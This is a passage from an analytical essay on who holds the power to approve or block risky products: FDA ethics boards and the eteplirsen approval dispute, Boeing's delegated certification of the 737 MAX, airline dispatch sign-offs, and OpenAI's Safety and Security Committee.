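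A board needs at least five members, including a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. Members with a conflicting interest may not take part in a review except to provide information. The rules make it slightly harder to refuse a study than to approve one. One experienced member can approve a low-risk study through a faster procedure, but refusing one requires a full meeting of the board. If the board refuses a study, it must give written reasons and let the researcher respond.

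The board's grounds for refusing a study are also limited. It weighs the risks to participants against the benefits to them and the value of the knowledge the study could produce, but it should not consider the long-range effects of applying that knowledge, such as effects on public policy.

In a life-threatening emergency, doctors can use an experimental treatment without the ethics board's prior approval if they tell the board within five working days. The FDA can also waive the review requirement.

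The institution sets up its own ethics board or relies on an outside one, and the regulations do not protect board members from removal. A sponsor can also take a refused study to a different board. In 2002 the FDA considered making sponsors disclose earlier refusals, but it dropped the idea in 2006. In 2009 investigators from Congress's Government Accountability Office invented a company and a surgical gel, and sent a deliberately risky study plan to three commercial boards. Two refused it, but the third approved it unanimously, and a real company would have needed only one approval.

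### Data monitoring committees

A data monitoring committee is a small group of outside doctors and statisticians who see a trial's results while it is running. In a blinded trial, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting the drug, so the committee may be the only people able to notice that the drug is killing patients. Even so, the committee can normally only advise the sponsor, which makes the decision. If the sponsor ignores advice to stop, an ethics board or the FDA may stop the trial.

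The committee has to avoid reacting to chance results. If statisticians analyse the results of a useless drug's trial once, at the usual 5% significance level, they have a 5% chance of a false positive. If they analyse the results at five equally spaced points during the trial and stop at the first positive one, the chance rises to about 14%. Committees therefore want much stronger evidence early in a trial than at the end.

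In September 1986, the committee monitoring the first large trial of AZT, an AIDS drug, recommended ending the comparison early. By then, 19 of the 137 patients on placebo had died, compared with one of the 145 on AZT. The manufacturer agreed and offered the drug to the placebo group. Waiting for the planned end would have given a better estimate of the benefit, but more of the placebo group would probably have died.

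### Clinical holds and marketing approval

A company that wants to test an unapproved drug on people must first apply to the FDA. It may start the trial 30 days after the FDA receives the application unless the agency objects. The trial also needs an ethics board's approval, so it cannot begin just because an overworked regulator failed to object in time.

The FDA stops a trial by issuing a clinical hold, which the Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010) defines as an order to delay a proposed trial or suspend a running one. FDA comments sent without such an order are "solely advisory". Under a full hold on a proposed study, nobody may receive the drug. If the study is already running, the regulation bars it from recruiting new patients.

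Once a hold is in place, the sponsor can no longer proceed just because the FDA hasn't objected. It has to wait until the FDA lifts the hold, though the FDA has committed to answering within 30 days of receiving the sponsor's complete response.

A drug can be marketed only after a regulator approves it. The FDA has target dates for these decisions, but a drug is not approved automatically if the agency misses one. The target date for eteplirsen, a muscular dystrophy drug, was May 26, 2016, and FDA officials were still arguing about the drug that September.

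### Eteplirsen: twelve boys and a protein

The FDA published both sides of that argument in its *Summary Review* (2016). Eteplirsen treats Duchenne muscular dystrophy, which affects about one boy in 3,600. Boys with the disease make little or no dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle cells from strain. They lose the ability to walk in childhood or adolescence and die between their teens and their thirties. Eteplirsen makes cells skip part of the faulty genetic instructions so they can produce a shortened form of the protein. It could suit about 13% of patients.

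Sarepta Therapeutics' main trial had only 12 boys. Four received a lower dose, four a higher dose and four a placebo, and after 24 weeks all 12 received the drug. The drug had no demonstrable effect at 24 or 48 weeks on the trial's main measure, how far the boys could walk in six minutes.

Sarepta's best hope was accelerated approval, which the FDA can grant based on a surrogate endpoint, a laboratory measure that stands in for a benefit patients would notice. The effect on the surrogate must be "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit, and the company must confirm that benefit afterwards. Everyone accepted dystrophin as a suitable surrogate but disputed how much of it the drug produced and whether that amount could benefit patients.

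A 2013 paper on the trial had reported a large increase in dystrophin, based on staining slices of muscle and counting the fibres that contained any of the protein. When three pathologists reread the images without knowing which boy or date each came from, most of the effect disappeared. The FDA then helped Sarepta improve its tests. After 180 weeks, about 17% of fibres stained positive, but a second method, which measures the quantity of dystrophin, found an average of only 0.93% of the normal amount.

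Even that figure was hard to interpret. Only three of the boys had usable tissue from before treatment, so Sarepta added samples from six patients outside the trial. The earlier samples also came from a different muscle.

The FDA asked for better data from a second trial. In 12 patients who had the same muscle sampled before and after 48 weeks of treatment, dystrophin rose by about 0.3% of the normal level. The rise was statistically significant, but only one patient gained more than 1%.

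### The case for refusing and the case for approving

The reviewers unanimously recommended refusal, and Ellis Unger, whose office would normally have made the final decision, agreed. Experts had suggested that patients needed about 10% of normal dystrophin for a measurable benefit. Unger compared the 0.3% rise to clearing a thirty-second of an inch from ten inches of snow. An outside advisory committee had voted 7–6 against accelerated approval in April, before the second trial's results arrived.

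Unger also thought an ineffective drug could do harm. Many boys were receiving their weekly infusions through implanted catheters, which can cause serious infections. Families might stop using steroids, which do slow the disease, and patients already on eteplirsen might be unwilling to join trials of something better.

Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, disagreed. She argued that nobody had established a minimum useful level of dystrophin. She thought the 10% figure probably came from staining tests, which gave higher readings than the newer method. In her view, a boy who kept walking for another six months would benefit greatly, even if his dystrophin did not reach the level found in milder forms of the disease. She also found that boys with more dystrophin had lost less function on a standard scale of movement.

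That last argument was weak. Across the nine boys in her table who could still walk, the correlation is about 0.8, but it depends heavily on two boys who had the most dystrophin and also shared a genetic deletion. Without them it falls to about 0.5, which could easily be chance in a group of seven.

Woodcock argued more broadly that regulators worry too much about approving a useless drug and too little about rejecting one that works. Her argument has some force here, because it takes more doubt to justify blocking a drug for a fatal disease with no good treatment. But Unger objected mainly that the evidence barely raised the likelihood of a benefit, and tolerating more doubt doesn't answer that objection.

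Unger also proposed a way to limit the harm of refusing approval. Sarepta could compare the current dose with a much higher one in its ongoing trial, while other boys received the drug at cost through an access programme. Woodcock feared that without approval the company would run out of money to study eteplirsen and similar drugs. She told the agency's appeal board that Sarepta "needed to be capitalized". This was a real risk, but it had no bearing on whether the drug worked.

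### An appeal that nobody decided on the science

Woodcock had leaned towards approval since 2014. On May 4, 2016, she told the reviewers she intended to approve the drug. She had not yet seen drafts of their final reviews. In June she told Sarepta to expect approval within four business days if the new data showed a meaningful increase. When she circulated her draft decision in July, most of the team no longer saw any point in arguing. One reviewer who knew the relevant research well did not comment on how she used it.

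Unger appealed to the commissioner's office. The FDA board that heard the appeal could judge only whether the process had been fair. It concluded that Unger had been able to make his case, but worried that Woodcock's early involvement could have "chilled scientific debate". It also noticed a gap in the procedure, because only Woodcock had reviewed Unger's scientific objections, and she had resolved the dispute in her own favour. The board urged the commissioner, Robert Califf, to review the science himself or appoint a panel. Its chair, acting chief scientist Luciana Borio, added her own opinion that the data did not support approval.

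Califf deferred to Woodcock on September 16. He wrote, in a passage quoted by BioPharma Dive, that overruling a centre director was "exceedingly rare" and would be appropriate only if the available data could not support the decision. According to Pink Sheet's *Exondys Approval*, he also said he had no technical expertise beyond that of the people already involved. In BioCentury's *Califf gives rationale for deferring Sarepta decision* (2016), he said he didn't think a political appointee should decide on individual products.

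That restraint is sensible, because a commissioner who can reverse scientific decisions can also do so for a president or a donor. But Califf could have appointed a panel without deciding the dispute himself. He declined, which left the centre director as both a party to the dispute and its final judge. Unger warned him that future drugs might win approval on a director's opinion alone, according to CQ Roll Call's *After Controversial Drug Decision, FDA Tries Transparency*.

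The FDA approved eteplirsen on September 19. Califf also called for the retraction of the 2013 paper, according to Retraction Watch's *Amid controversial Sarepta approval decision, FDA head calls for key study retraction*. The appeal did not change the outcome, but it produced a record of who had overruled whom, on what evidence, and when the reviewers had given up.

### What happened to the drug

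The approval required Sarepta to run another trial to show that eteplirsen preserves motor function, according to RAPS's *Sarepta Wins Controversial FDA Approval*, which also reports that the company's shares had risen by more than 80%. Sarepta was due to submit the final results in 2021, but the trial was still running in 2024. The company could sell the drug in the meantime, which reduced the pressure to finish the trial. In 2018 the European regulator recommended refusing approval because the evidence of benefit was inadequate.

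Unger's fear about precedent was at least partly justified. In August 2019 he refused golodirsen, a similar Sarepta drug, citing risks of infection and kidney damage. Sarepta appealed within the FDA, a more senior official reversed the refusal, and the agency approved the drug that December. In golodirsen's trial, average dystrophin had risen from 0.10% to 1.02% of normal.

In November 2025, Sarepta announced that a placebo-controlled trial of golodirsen and a third drug of the same kind, casimersen, had missed its main goal. The trial measured how fast more than 200 boys could climb four steps. The result weakens the argument that small increases in dystrophin are likely to predict a benefit, but the trial did not test eteplirsen and does not prove that any of the three drugs is useless.

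Some patients have done well on the drug. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *This Pittsburgh man with a rare form of muscular dystrophy* (October 2026) profiled Billy Ellsworth, who was "bucking the odds" while taking it. Duchenne progresses at different speeds in different patients, so one good outcome can't show what would have happened without treatment. Only a controlled trial could show that, and ten years earlier the reviewers had wanted one before approval.

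### More recent overrides

A later override also involved Sarepta. In June 2024 Peter Marks, who ran the FDA's centre for vaccines and gene therapies, overruled the review team and two senior officials to expand approval of the company's Duchenne gene therapy, Elevidys. A trial of 125 boys had missed its main goal, but Marks gave more weight to secondary results, such as how quickly the boys could get up from the floor. The expansion included boys who could no longer walk, whom the trial had not tested.

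By June 2025, two of those boys had died of liver failure after treatment. In July the FDA asked Sarepta to stop shipping Elevidys, and on the same day it placed binding clinical holds on the company's trials of related gene therapies. Sarepta at first refused to stop supplying boys who could still walk, but agreed to a full pause three days later. The FDA could have moved to suspend the licence for Elevidys, but that is a much heavier step than a hold. Shipments to boys who could walk soon resumed, and in November the FDA removed boys who could not walk from the approved use and added its strongest warning.

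The deaths count against extending approval to the patients whose benefit was least certain. They don't show that every part of Marks's decision was wrong, since the drug remains available to boys who can walk.

Marks's successor, Vinay Prasad, overruled reviewers in the opposite direction. In May 2025 the FDA's vaccine reviewers judged that the benefits of COVID-19 vaccines from Novavax and Moderna outweighed the risks for everyone aged 12 and over, and supported approving them for that group. Prasad limited both vaccines to people aged 65 and over and younger people with a condition that put them at higher risk. He reasoned that most people had some immunity and severe illness had become less common, so even rare or unknown side effects might outweigh the benefit for healthy younger people. As with eteplirsen, the FDA published the memoranda, so outsiders could see that the restriction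 was Prasad's decision.

In February 2026, Moderna disclosed that the FDA had refused to review its new flu vaccine, in a letter that Prasad signed. STAT, a medical news outlet, reported that he had overruled staff who were ready to review it. The agency accepted a revised application about a week after the disclosure. Refusing to review an application is a powerful form of veto, because the reviewers never produce findings that a director would have to answer.

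Each director in these cases applied a personal view of how much doubt was acceptable, and a company's prospects could change when a new director took over. The cases do not show that senior officials are always more lenient or always stricter than their staff.

### What delay and premature approval cost

Two heart drugs provide one of the clearest warnings about surrogate endpoints. In the 1980s, doctors gave encainide and flecainide to heart-attack survivors because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which were known to predict sudden death. A randomised trial then compared the drugs with placebo in 1,498 patients. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 people treated. The drugs increased deaths even though they suppressed the irregular heartbeats. Without the placebo group,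 doctors could have blamed the deaths on heart disease.

In JAMA in 2024, Ian Liu and colleagues followed up 46 uses of cancer drugs that had received accelerated approval more than five years earlier. Confirmatory trials had shown that patients lived longer or better in 20 of them, or 43%. The other 26 were not all failures, because some trials were unfinished and others had measured only another surrogate. The FDA had converted 29 of the 46 to regular approval, so conversion did not always mean that a trial had shown a benefit to patients.

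Delay also causes deaths. In 2008, Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated the effect of a 1992 law that let the FDA charge companies fees, hire more reviewers and work to deadlines. Using data on approval times, sales and later withdrawals, they calculated that faster access had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 life-years. Their extreme upper estimate of the harm from drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons was 56,000 life-years. The benefit estimate depends on assumptions about how much each drug improved patients' health, which sales figures don't directly measure.

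The law mainly paid for the FDA to do the same review sooner, so this isn't evidence for a lower standard of proof. Hiring more reviewers can reduce the harm from delay without more bad drugs being approved, whereas accepting weaker evidence gets good drugs approved at the expense of letting more bad ones through.

Review deadlines may have made approvals less safe. A 2008 study by Daniel Carpenter and colleagues compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. The odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for the drugs approved just before a deadline. Few drugs were withdrawn, so the estimate was very uncertain, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 27.8, and FDA staff disputed some of the data. If the effect is real, a deadline can push reviewers towards approval even when a missed deadline leaves the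 drug off the market.

How strict the FDA should be depends on the disease, as Isakov and colleagues found, and also on how quickly the agency can correct a mistake. Unger pointed out in 2016 that the FDA had never managed to take a drug off the market for lack of confirmed benefit after accelerated approval. It finally did so in 2023 with Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth. The FDA had approved Makena in 2011. A trial of about 1,700 women had found no benefit by 2019, but the drug stayed on sale for another four years.

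In December 2022, Congress gave the agency a faster procedure for withdrawing such drugs and let it require that the confirmatory trial be under way before approval. If that second power had existed in 2016, Woodcock could have approved eteplirsen on the same thin evidence but made Sarepta start enrolling patients in the confirmatory trial first.

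## Boeing and the FAA: safety approval delegated to company employees

In the disputes over eteplirsen and the COVID-19 vaccines, the reviewers and the officials who overruled them all worked for the government. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify every new American airliner, lets the manufacturer's employees do most of the checking on its behalf. This transfer of approval work from a regulator to employees of the company it regulates is called delegation. Quality units in drug factories also work for the firm they check, but they don't act on the regulator's behalf.

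The main source on how delegation failed at Boeing is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation into two crashes that killed 346 people. They received about 600,000 pages of records and held two dozen formal interviews. The report harshly criticizes both Boeing and the FAA, but a panel appointed by the Transportation Secretary judged the certification process more favorably.

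### How Boeing employees approve Boeing aircraft

Boeing needs a type certificate for the design of an aircraft and a production certificate for the factory that builds it. Each finished plane then needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it is safe to operate. For a new version of an old model, the FAA can amend the existing type certificate, as it did for the 737 MAX in March 2017, half a century after the first 737. Such a review concentrates on what has changed, so the manufacturer can keep some older features that would break the rules for a new design.

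Under Part 183 of the federal aviation regulations, the FAA can give a company an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). The company forms a unit of its own employees to do certification work for the FAA. At Boeing, engineers have to show that a part of the design complies with the rules, and a member of the unit decides on the FAA's behalf whether it does. The FAA reviews some of the unit's work and issues the type certificate itself. It can also let the unit issue airworthiness certificates for finished planes.

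A unit member can therefore block a design by declining to find that it complies. But Boeing pays and manages the members, and a Boeing vice president ran the unit while the company was developing the MAX.

The practical case for delegation is strong. Aviation regulators around the world use it because a manufacturer's engineers often know a system better than any official could. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told Congress that doing all the delegated work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. He also often cited the safety record of American airlines, which had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018. That record is limited evidence of the ODA programme's safety, because most of the planes flying in those years had designs that the FAA had approved before the programme took full effect in 2009. Boeing developed the 787 and the 737 MAX under the programme, and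 the FAA had to ground both.

The FAA intended to delegate approval of well-understood, low-risk designs and to keep anything new or critical to safety for itself. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the MAX, or 32%. By November 2016, four months before approval, Boeing's unit had 79 of 91 tasks, or 87%, according to figures that the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure took from the Transportation Department's inspector general.

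### What unit members knew about MCAS

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the nose rose too far, MCAS automatically moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose back down. Most pilots did not know the system existed.

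MCAS relied on only one of the plane's two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor wrongly reported a steep angle, MCAS would push the nose down in level flight, and could do it again each time the pilots recovered. Boeing expected pilots to recognise the fault and deal with it. Federal guidance assumed they would respond within four seconds.

Several unit members knew facts that cast doubt on this design.

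| When | What one or more unit members knew | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| From 2012 | A Boeing test pilot in a simulator took over ten seconds to respond to MCAS and called the result "catastrophic" | The committee found no evidence that any of the four who knew told the FAA |
| 2013 | Boeing planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, to avoid more certification work and pilot training | A unit member agreed to the plan; the committee found no evidence that the FAA heard of it |
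| 2015 | The failure of one sensor might set off MCAS | A unit member raised this inside Boeing, which kept the single sensor |
| 2016 | Pilots might struggle if MCAS activated repeatedly or received faulty data | A unit member raised this inside Boeing but did not tell the FAA |
| 2017–2018 | Boeing was delivering planes on which a warning that the two sensors disagreed did not work | The unit member took no action to inform the FAA |

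The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that in several cases unit members were not required to pass the information on to the FAA. They had authority to judge compliance, but no general duty to report their concerns to the agency. The questions from 2015 and 2016 were the right ones, but they went no further than Boeing colleagues who had a schedule to meet.

In March 2016 two senior managers of the MAX programme approved a redesign that let MCAS move the stabiliser further at low speed. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove references to MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign's approval with the request to the FAA. In a January 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two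 of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury later acquitted the only one charged.

The FAA was also at fault. Its offices communicated poorly with one another, and its staff did not press Boeing hard enough on pilot training and technical design. Neither Boeing nor the FAA classed MCAS as critical to safety, which would have brought closer scrutiny. No FAA employee was overruled after refusing to approve MCAS. The agency had the authority to reject it but did not know there was a reason to, like the uninformed principal in Aghion and Tirole's model.

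On other questions, FAA specialists did object, but senior FAA managers overruled them and sided with Boeing. The specialists thought the MAX's rudder cables were too vulnerable to debris from a failing engine, and they opposed a change to the 787's lightning protection. Moving work from company employees back to the FAA would not have helped in these cases, because the FAA's own managers made the final decisions.

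### The two crashes

On October 28, 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit, told the crew which switches would cut power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain reported several warnings but did not report that the crew had used those switches. The next day, a different crew took off in the same plane. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

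On March 10, 2019, a sensor failed on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa. MCAS activated four times in a flight of about six minutes, and all 157 people on board died.

Other things went wrong besides Boeing's design. A Florida repair shop with poor records had rebuilt the Lion Air sensor, and critics blamed the airlines' maintenance and the pilots. But both captains had more than 5,000 hours on 737s, and a design that requires quick, correct action after one sensor fails leaves little room for ordinary mistakes.

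It is less certain that a full review of the MAX as a new aircraft would have caught the problem. Experts told the Transportation Secretary's panel that such a review would not have been more rigorous or produced a safer plane. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX called that conclusion "utterly incorrect", because a new design would have had to meet modern rules on alerting the crew. The engineer's argument is more convincing on alerts, but a fuller review would have helped with MCAS itself only if Boeing had described the system accurately.

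### Pressure on the people who sign

In November 2016, at the height of the MAX's certification, Boeing surveyed its unit members. Of those who responded, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. That concern matters because the FAA depended on unit members to tell it when managers pressured them. A whistleblower gave the results to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The survey doesn't show that anyone approved a part they thought unsafe, and people who had felt pressure may have been more likely to respond.

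Much of the pressure came from the schedule. Managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room to mark milestones such as the first flight. After that flight, Boeing rewarded the MAX's chief engineer with restricted stock options for keeping to the schedule.

The FAA was poorly placed to notice problems. Its Boeing office had 45 employees to oversee about 1,500 unit members. Only 24 of the employees were engineers, which left more than 60 unit members for each engineer, and only six of the engineers were senior. In 2015 the inspector general found that the FAA's oversight often turned up paperwork errors instead of faults that could disable a critical system. In February 2017, a month before the FAA approved the MAX, unions representing its staff warned that the agency was moving engineers from checking designs to auditing them after approval. They pointed out that airlines would already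 be flying any unsafe design an audit found. The unions had an interest in keeping their members' work, but their objection to relying on later audits is sound.

The FAA had known about the conflict of interest for years. In a December 2015 settlement covering 13 investigations, Boeing agreed that the holders of the top two posts in the unit "will not advocate" for the company. Boeing paid $12 million and faced up to $24 million more if it broke the terms. It had made over $80 billion in gross profit in the years when most of the violations took place. In 2021 the FAA collected $5.4 million of the extra penalty.

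### What Congress changed in 2020

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which required the FAA, from 2022, to approve each new unit member at companies that design aircraft. A decade earlier, the inspector general had complained that the ODA programme gave the agency too small a part in choosing unit members. The law also made it illegal for supervisors at makers of large airliners to interfere with unit members' work for the FAA, and allowed fines for violations. It provided for FAA safety staff to advise unit members and stay in direct contact with them, so that engineers could raise concerns outside the company.

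Other clauses dealt with the failure to pass on information about MCAS. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change a plane's flight path without a command from the crew. Before the FAA delegates a finding on a critical design feature, it must check the assumptions about how pilots will behave. These duties may matter more than the ban on interference, because they don't depend on one employee having the courage to speak up.

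Boeing still employs the members. The law defines interference as either blatant or egregious behaviour, such as harassment or threats, or giving members duties that conflict with their work for the FAA. That definition makes it hard to catch a manager who quietly recommends a smaller raise for a member.

An expert panel set up by the law made 27 findings and 53 recommendations in its February 2024 report, which the FAA published. Patient Safety Learning's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* (2024) summarises the most important finding for unit members. Boeing had reorganised the unit's management, which reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation, but managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings used to decide furloughs. Both threats are part of K, the personal cost of refusing in the calculation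 for a Qualified Person, so the reorganisation lowered K but did not eliminate it.

Some employees told the panel that they had reported safety concerns and then not received a raise they expected, according to ArcaMax's *Boeing workers still scared to raise safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts*. Contractors in the unit felt the scrutiny they faced depended on whether their reports were positive. The panel also found that Boeing and the FAA had both overruled unit members' findings. Boeing replied that it strictly prohibits retaliation. These accounts don't prove retaliation in any one case, since an employee can miss a raise for many reasons, but they show that unit members had grounds to worry about it three years after the law passed.

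In a hearing statement published by the Senate Commerce Committee, a senator went further and said that interference was still occurring. The statement also noted that the FAA had given Boeing 90 days, rather than the six months the panel suggested, to produce an action plan. The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations. *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) assigns 44 of them to Boeing, seven to the FAA and two to both.

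Stronger evidence of interference came in September 2025, when the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. One allegation was that a Boeing employee outside the unit had pressed a unit member to approve a MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, although the member had already determined that the plane did not comply with the standards. If the allegation is right, the member's judgement was correct, but the ban did not stop a colleague from trying to change it.

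### The FAA's own power to stop Boeing

The FAA can also ground a type of aircraft without waiting for anyone at Boeing to refuse approval. In 2013 it kept the 787 out of service for three and a half months after batteries caught fire. To ground a type, officials have to decide that a plane already carrying passengers is too dangerous to fly, possibly before they understand the fault.

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA sent pilots an emergency directive on how to respond to the problem, without naming MCAS. Its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The estimate covered decades of flying by a much larger future fleet, so a crash in the next few months may have looked unlikely. It also assumed that most crews would respond correctly, an assumption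 that had just failed. The FAA grounded the MAX on March 13, 2019, three days after the second crash and after China, the European Union and Canada had acted. American airlines could not carry passengers on it again until the FAA lifted the order in November 2020.

The FAA also stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019, so FAA inspectors had the final say on each new plane. They approved the Alaska Airlines MAX 9 that lost a door plug, a panel covering an unused exit, in flight on January 5, 2024, though nobody died. Investigators found that four bolts meant to hold the plug in place were missing when the plane left Boeing's factory. The FAA's final approval did not prevent the accident because the cabin lining hid the fault by the time inspectors issued the certificate.

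The FAA grounded 171 planes with the same panel for almost three weeks. It also took the less common step of limiting MAX production to 38 a month. A grounding suits a known defect that airlines can inspect and fix, but this defect came from how the factory worked. The cap let Boeing keep selling planes but required it to improve before building them faster. Each proposed increase in production became a hold point, like those in nuclear construction.

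The cap's own effect on Boeing's output is less clear. Output fell well below 38 a month in 2024, according to AP News' *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets for flight* (2025), so other problems were limiting production for much of that year. The cap mattered more once the factory recovered. Yamat and Funk (2025) reported that the FAA raised it to 42 in October 2025, after inspectors had reviewed the production lines. In May 2026 Boeing passed a review for a rate of 47, 24% above the original limit. Boeing had once hoped to build 57 a month at its main 737 factory, but AviationPros quotes its chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, as saying that the factory could not reach that rate "with our current safety and quality processes".

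### How Boeing got its certificates back

The FAA gradually restored Boeing's right to issue airworthiness certificates. From September 29, 2025, Boeing and the agency issued them on alternating weeks for some MAX and 787 planes. The FAA (2025) said this would free its inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly. Someone watching those stages might have noticed the missing bolts.

Alternating weeks also made it possible to test whether Boeing's inspectors were more lenient than the FAA's. Both groups inspected planes from the same factories over the same period, so the more lenient group should have reported fewer faults. The FAA (2026) said the findings had been comparable over eight months, and on July 20, 2026, it let Boeing resume issuing certificates for all MAX and 787 planes.

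This is better evidence than regulators usually have before they delegate a task, but Boeing's inspectors knew which weeks were theirs and that the company's authority depended on the result. They may be less careful once the comparison ends. The announcement also gave no counts, so outsiders can't tell how large a difference the test could have detected. And the comparison covered the final check on finished planes, not the approval of designs, where the MCAS failure occurred.

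The FAA has kept more of the work of approving designs. It approved the smallest version of the MAX, the MAX 7, on August 3, 2026, after almost a decade of review. The FAA (2026) says it performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and other critical areas. It required changes to the flight-control software and crew alerts. It also required a new engine anti-ice system because the old one could overheat and weaken the structure around the engine. Boeing had asked for a temporary exemption from the relevant rules but withdrew the request after the door-plug accident.

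The 2020 law barred the FAA from certifying airliners without a modern crew-alerting system after December 27, 2022. When Boeing was about to miss that deadline with the MAX 7 and the larger MAX 10, Congress lifted it for both and required other safety improvements instead. This resembles conditional approval, except that legislators set the conditions.

The FAA approved Boeing's MAX 10 on October 20, 2026. Boeing once expected to deliver the first one in 2023 and now expects to do so in 2027, according to OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines* (2026). Customers are waiting for 1,555 of the planes. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy, whose department includes the FAA, called the approval "a major win for American manufacturing". The decision may well have been right, but a department that celebrates a manufacturer's success has a reason not to delay approval.

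*Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the FAA had added a new 737 assembly line in Everett, Washington, to Boeing's production certificate by November 23, 2026. Boeing still had to complete an FAA audit before it could deliver planes from the line or speed up production. In late 2026, Boeing's employees were again certifying finished planes, while the FAA controlled how many the company could build and where. The FAA renewed Boeing's ODA for three years in 2025, so it will have to decide by mid-2028 whether to continue the arrangement.

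### Two people who must agree before a flight

Two airline employees can each stop a flight from departing. Section 121.533 of the federal aviation regulations makes the captain and the aircraft dispatcher, who plans and follows flights from the ground, jointly responsible for planning, delaying and releasing a domestic flight. A related rule tells them to sign the release only if both believe the flight can be made safely, and neither can overrule the other's refusal.

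Requiring two signatures catches more unsafe flights but also delays more safe ones. Suppose each person detects 80% of unsafe flights and wrongly objects to 10% of safe ones, and their mistakes are independent.

| Rule for departure | Unsafe flights that depart | Safe flights held back |
|---|---|---|
| One person decides | 20% | 10% |
| Both must agree | 4% | 19% |
| Either can approve | 36% | 1% |

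A drug company that can take a refused trial to another ethics board effectively needs only one board to approve it. An airline flight needs the approval of both the captain and the dispatcher. Both may rely on the same wrong forecast, but each also has information the other lacks. The dispatcher can follow storms and airport closures along the whole route, and the captain knows the state of the plane and crew.

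The airline pays both the captain and the dispatcher, as Boeing pays its unit members, so employment by the company doesn't by itself make a veto worthless. But a dispatcher who refuses delays only one flight, and the two can often settle the matter within minutes by adding fuel or changing the route. A unit member who refuses a flight-control system may delay an aircraft programme worth billions of dollars. Captains and dispatchers also hold personal certificates that the FAA can suspend or revoke, and the captain will be on the plane. Because all scheduled American airlines follow the rule, no one can easily measure how many accidents it prevents.

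After take-off, dispatchers must still cancel or replan a flight if they or the captain think it can't continue safely as planned. The captain is in command in the air, though, and may continue towards the original destination if nothing else would be safer. At charter airlines, the captain instead shares responsibility with the director of operations, a senior manager who also has to keep the airline's planes flying.

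## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a small group of directors of the nonprofit that controls the company, can stop the release of a model even if it has passed every test the company set for it. The Boeing employees who approve designs, by contrast, act for the FAA, which can take back the approval work. OpenAI has published little about how the committee uses its power, and the best evidence comes from testimony in a lawsuit.

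The committee had much less power when OpenAI created it in May 2024. According to ITPro's *OpenAI says it’s charting a "path to AGI"*, it could only make recommendations to the full board, and its leaders were three directors and Sam Altman, the chief executive. Altman was therefore helping to review models his own company wanted to release.

That September, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced an independent committee without Altman. Zico Kolter, director of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired it. The other members were the chief executive of Quora, a retired army general and a former general counsel of Sony. The committee could now delay a release until the company dealt with safety concerns, but it held that authority "along with the full board".

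### From staff advice to a decision

Most of the work of judging a model happens below the committee. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the rules for models that could cause severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" level in any of these needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches "Critical", meaning it could create a new kind of threat, also needs them during development.

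Staff test each model and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of leaders from across OpenAI. If the group concludes that the model has crossed a threshold, it reviews the planned safeguards. It can then recommend release, ask for more tests or propose stronger safeguards.

| Who | Power under the framework | If they do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Recommend | Leadership can decide without it |
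| Chief executive, or someone he designates | Decide on release and accept any remaining risk | The model waits |
| Safety and Security Committee | Review decisions and demand reports | The decision stands |
| Board of directors | Reverse the decision or order a different course | The decision stands |

The Safety Advisory Group has no blocking authority. OpenAI states that the group cannot "filibuster", so leadership doesn't have to wait for its advice. Leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses the chair, who makes its final decisions. A member who often recommends against release may not get a second term.

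When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the group has the final say, which makes it harder for a product team to avoid review by calling a new model a minor update. OpenAI also documents the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary, so some of them can find out if the chief executive overrules the group.

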